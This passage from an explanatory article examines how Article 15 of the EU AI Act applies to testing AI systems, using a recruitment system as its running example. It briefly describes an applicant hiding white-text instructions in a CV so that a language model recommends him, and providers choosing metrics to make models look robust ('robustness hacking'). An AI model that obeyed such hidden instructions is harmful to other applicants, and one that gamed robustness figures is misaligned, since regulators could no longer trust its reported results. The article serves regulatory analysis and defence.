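The system is perfectly robust to scanning when measured by accuracy, and its precision improves. But it misses twice as many suitable applicants as before, because it recommends fewer people when it can't read the text. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could choose a metric that makes a model look robust. They call for research on such "robustness hacking" and want standards to explain how to choose the metric.

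The Act is also unclear about how robust a system has to be. Paragraph 1 calls for an "appropriate level", while paragraph 4 says "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues treat the first phrase as a general principle and the second as its meaning for robustness. Even on this reading, providers may take account of the state of the art and the system's purpose, and the Act accepts some remaining risk. The company could probably defend its lost recall if no available software read the scans better, but it would have more trouble if a free program did.

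### Feedback loops

The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the recruitment system retrains every month on the interview results of the people it recommended. If it wrongly rejects applicants with career breaks, the new data will contain no interview results for them and can't correct the mistake, while the system's accuracy on interviewed applicants may even rise.

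To find such errors, the company needs information about people the system rejected. In the original test, the system rejected 8,900 applicants, 200 of whom were suitable. Recruiters who reviewed a random 300 of these rejections would expect to find about seven suitable applicants. Finding seven would show that the system misses suitable people, but seven is far too few to show whether it misses one group more than another.

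A model that never retrains can also cause a feedback loop, for instance if applicants learn which phrases improve their results and start using them. The special rule doesn't mention such models, but Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may still have to address the loop under paragraph 1 because it can reduce accuracy.

### The same hidden text as an attack or an accident

Article 15(5) deals with attacks, including poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attempts to extract confidential information. An applicant might use hidden white text in his CV to instruct a language model to recommend him. Testers would gather the evidence by running attacks adapted to the system and penetration tests on its conventional parts, such as the applicant database.

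Machine-learning researchers would call resistance to the hidden line adversarial robustness, but the Act puts it under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" only for resistance to accidental causes. The distinction is hard to apply here, because another applicant could copy a CV template without noticing that it contains the same line. The system would receive the same text and make the same mistake, yet the deliberate case falls under paragraph 5 and the accidental one under paragraph 4.

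The required level also differs, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this may be because providers have more control over accidents than over outsiders. Testers can use the same CVs for both duties, but for accidents they need to estimate how often such text occurs and how much harm it does on average, while for attacks they need to search for the most damaging text.

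The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 adds to the confusion because its definition of a cyber threat covers accidental causes as well as deliberate ones. A certificate under that law can count as evidence of cybersecurity under the AI Act, although the two laws use the word differently.

Providers must also address "AI specific vulnerabilities", another term that the Act leaves undefined. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a weakness as specific to AI if it would disappear when hand-written rules replaced the model. The hidden instruction meets this test because fixed rules wouldn't follow it, but hidden keywords don't because they would also work on a simple keyword filter. The proposal is easy to use, but it puts two versions of the same trick into different legal categories.

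### Systems and their models

Article 15 applies to systems, but most machine-learning tests examine models. Besides the model, the recruitment system includes software that extracts text from files, a database, and a screen that shows recruiters the recommendations. If the extraction software scrambles two-column CVs, a test that feeds clean text to the model will miss the problem.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and combine the results into an overall assessment. They mention that components may depend on each other. This could be a serious difficulty because components, like a model and its guard, can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Providers therefore also need to test the complete system, from the original file to the recruiter's decision.

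The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as large language models, directly. If such a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must protect it against attacks and carry out adversarial tests. Nolte and colleagues find no explicit duty to make these models robust to accidental disturbances. If the recruitment company builds its system on such a model, it therefore has to find out for itself how well the model handles scanned CVs.

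### "Consistent" performance

The Act requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but defines neither word. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* offers one technical interpretation, connecting paragraph 1 with containers, which package a program with the software it needs so that it always runs in the same environment. Containers remove one cause of variation but do not address changes in the applicants.

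Nolte and colleagues consider a statistical interpretation, in which performance is consistent if accuracy or robustness has low variance over time. They add that the acceptable variance depends on the context. Suppose the recruitment system's true recall is 80% and 100 suitable people apply each month. Chance alone would give the monthly figure a standard deviation of four percentage points, so a recall of 76% in March and 84% in April would not be evidence of inconsistency.

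Judging systems by variance also penalizes improvement. A system that finds exactly 60% of suitable applicants every month has a variance of zero, while one that improves from 75% to 90% over a year has a high variance even though it is better every month. A minimum recall would be more useful. Providers could check, for each new version and at regular intervals, that recall hasn't fallen below the declared figure by more than chance would explain.

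### Harmonised standards

Article 15 contains no numbers or test methods. Under EU product law, those details belong in harmonised standards, which recognised standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider who doesn't use it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

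A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for the AI Act. The Commission sends observers and can refuse to list a standard, but it says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal objectives. The committee will therefore have a large say in what "appropriate" means.

Napolitano (2026) makes this point about bias in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The draft standard prEN 18283, which opened for public comment in October 2026, will help determine how providers test for bias and what counts as fair. She illustrates the stakes with two 2025 decisions in which Dutch and French equality bodies found that Facebook's algorithm for delivering job adverts discriminated.

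The process is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't find out who the experts represent. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity and that it monitors the committee closely. In November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, sided at least partly with the critics, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

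### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. In October 2025, the two organisations asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A draft can now skip its formal vote if the public consultation goes well, in which case the committee deals with any comments in the next version.

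The EU then postponed the duties themselves in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for recruitment and other sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The regulation justifies the delay by the late arrival of standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities.

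EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act, appeared in July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, which concerns how providers organise their work. The recruitment company could follow the standard carefully without learning whether 80% recall is enough.

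The standard on accuracy and robustness will take longer. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project entry from the German standards institute, gives January 2027 as the date for a draft covering both subjects. The committee seems to be splitting the work, because DIN also lists one project on accuracy and another on robustness, both of which began on 4 August 2026. It is unclear whether they will replace the joint draft. The published summary of that draft describes transparency instead of accuracy or robustness, apparently by mistake.

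Some AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The 2026 regulation confirms that meeting that law's conditions is another way for providers of these systems to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, provided the declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

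Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. Even if they are not, the delay solves little for testers, since the wording of Article 15 is as vague as before.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the new duties. A provider that puts a system on the market before the starting date can keep selling the same type and model without complying until the design changes significantly. The recruitment company could therefore launch its system in November 2027 and not have to comply with Article 15 for years, but if it intends the system for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. It is hard to tell whether retraining counts as a significant design change, because new parameters can change any output while the design on paper stays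 the same.

### What published standards ask of testers

International standards on testing AI already exist, though following them does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 applies an established series of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. Testers of the recruitment system would plan their tests according to risk, design test cases and document the results, much as they would for a payroll program. This process works well for both systems, but it doesn't set a limit on how many suitable applicants the recruitment system is allowed to miss.

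The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second explains how to use formal methods. Testers choose a property, such as an unchanged classification, and a range of inputs over which to prove it. A provider could choose a range that allows pixel changes of 1/255 or of 8/255, and the property is far harder to prove over the larger range.

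Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. The AI Act leaves them to the laws of their own sectors, which are to adopt similar requirements, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group. Cars have both an AI standard and a conventional counterpart to compare it with. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm.

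For grade D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, but it sets no failure rate for software. Chips wear out or break at rates that engineers can estimate, whereas a coding fault is present from the start. The standard therefore specifies how engineers should develop and test software. For instance, it strongly recommends branch coverage and MC/DC for the most critical code.

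ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers must define safety requirements for the AI component, collect data that suit its conditions of use, test it, and present an argument that connects the evidence. The standard doesn't give testers of SMIRK's detector a criterion as definite as MC/DC or set a minimum detection rate, so SMIRK's developers would have to justify their 93% themselves.

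### Numerical thresholds or a process

Article 9 already requires providers to set thresholds before they test, so the dispute is mostly about who should choose them. Nolte and colleagues want standards to define the required level of robustness and cybersecurity, though they leave specific thresholds to future work. EU law permits this, because a standard may specify performance levels as well as test methods.

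Fixed numbers would make systems easier to compare and inspect. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists some evidence that an inspector only has to confirm exists, such as penetration test results. Other questions need judgement, including whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use. If a standard set the threshold, the inspector would only have to compare the system's measured accuracy with it. Napolitano worries that without fixed numbers, limited transparency and oversight leave companies considerable power to decide what counts as fair.

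However, as with the ethics guidelines, no single threshold suits every use, and standards are slow to change. Providers may also meet a threshold without achieving its purpose. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that they would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's. To meet this threshold, a system that recommends 10% of men has to recommend at least 8% of women. Anyone can check that, but a system could pass by choosing the most suitable men and picking women at random.

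A general standard could follow the compromise in ISO 26262, which sets numbers for what engineers can measure and a process for what they can't. Testers can measure a recruitment system's recall, so the standard could leave the required recall open and specify how strong the evidence must be. For example, it could allow providers to declare only a figure they can support with 95% confidence. A company whose system found 800 of 1,000 suitable applicants could then declare about 78%, while a rival whose system found 80 of 100 could declare only about 73%.

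This rule would suit many kinds of system and would reward providers for testing more, but it wouldn't stop a provider from honestly declaring a poor result. Preventing that requires a minimum level, which a standard for recruitment software or chest X-rays can set better than a standard for AI in general.
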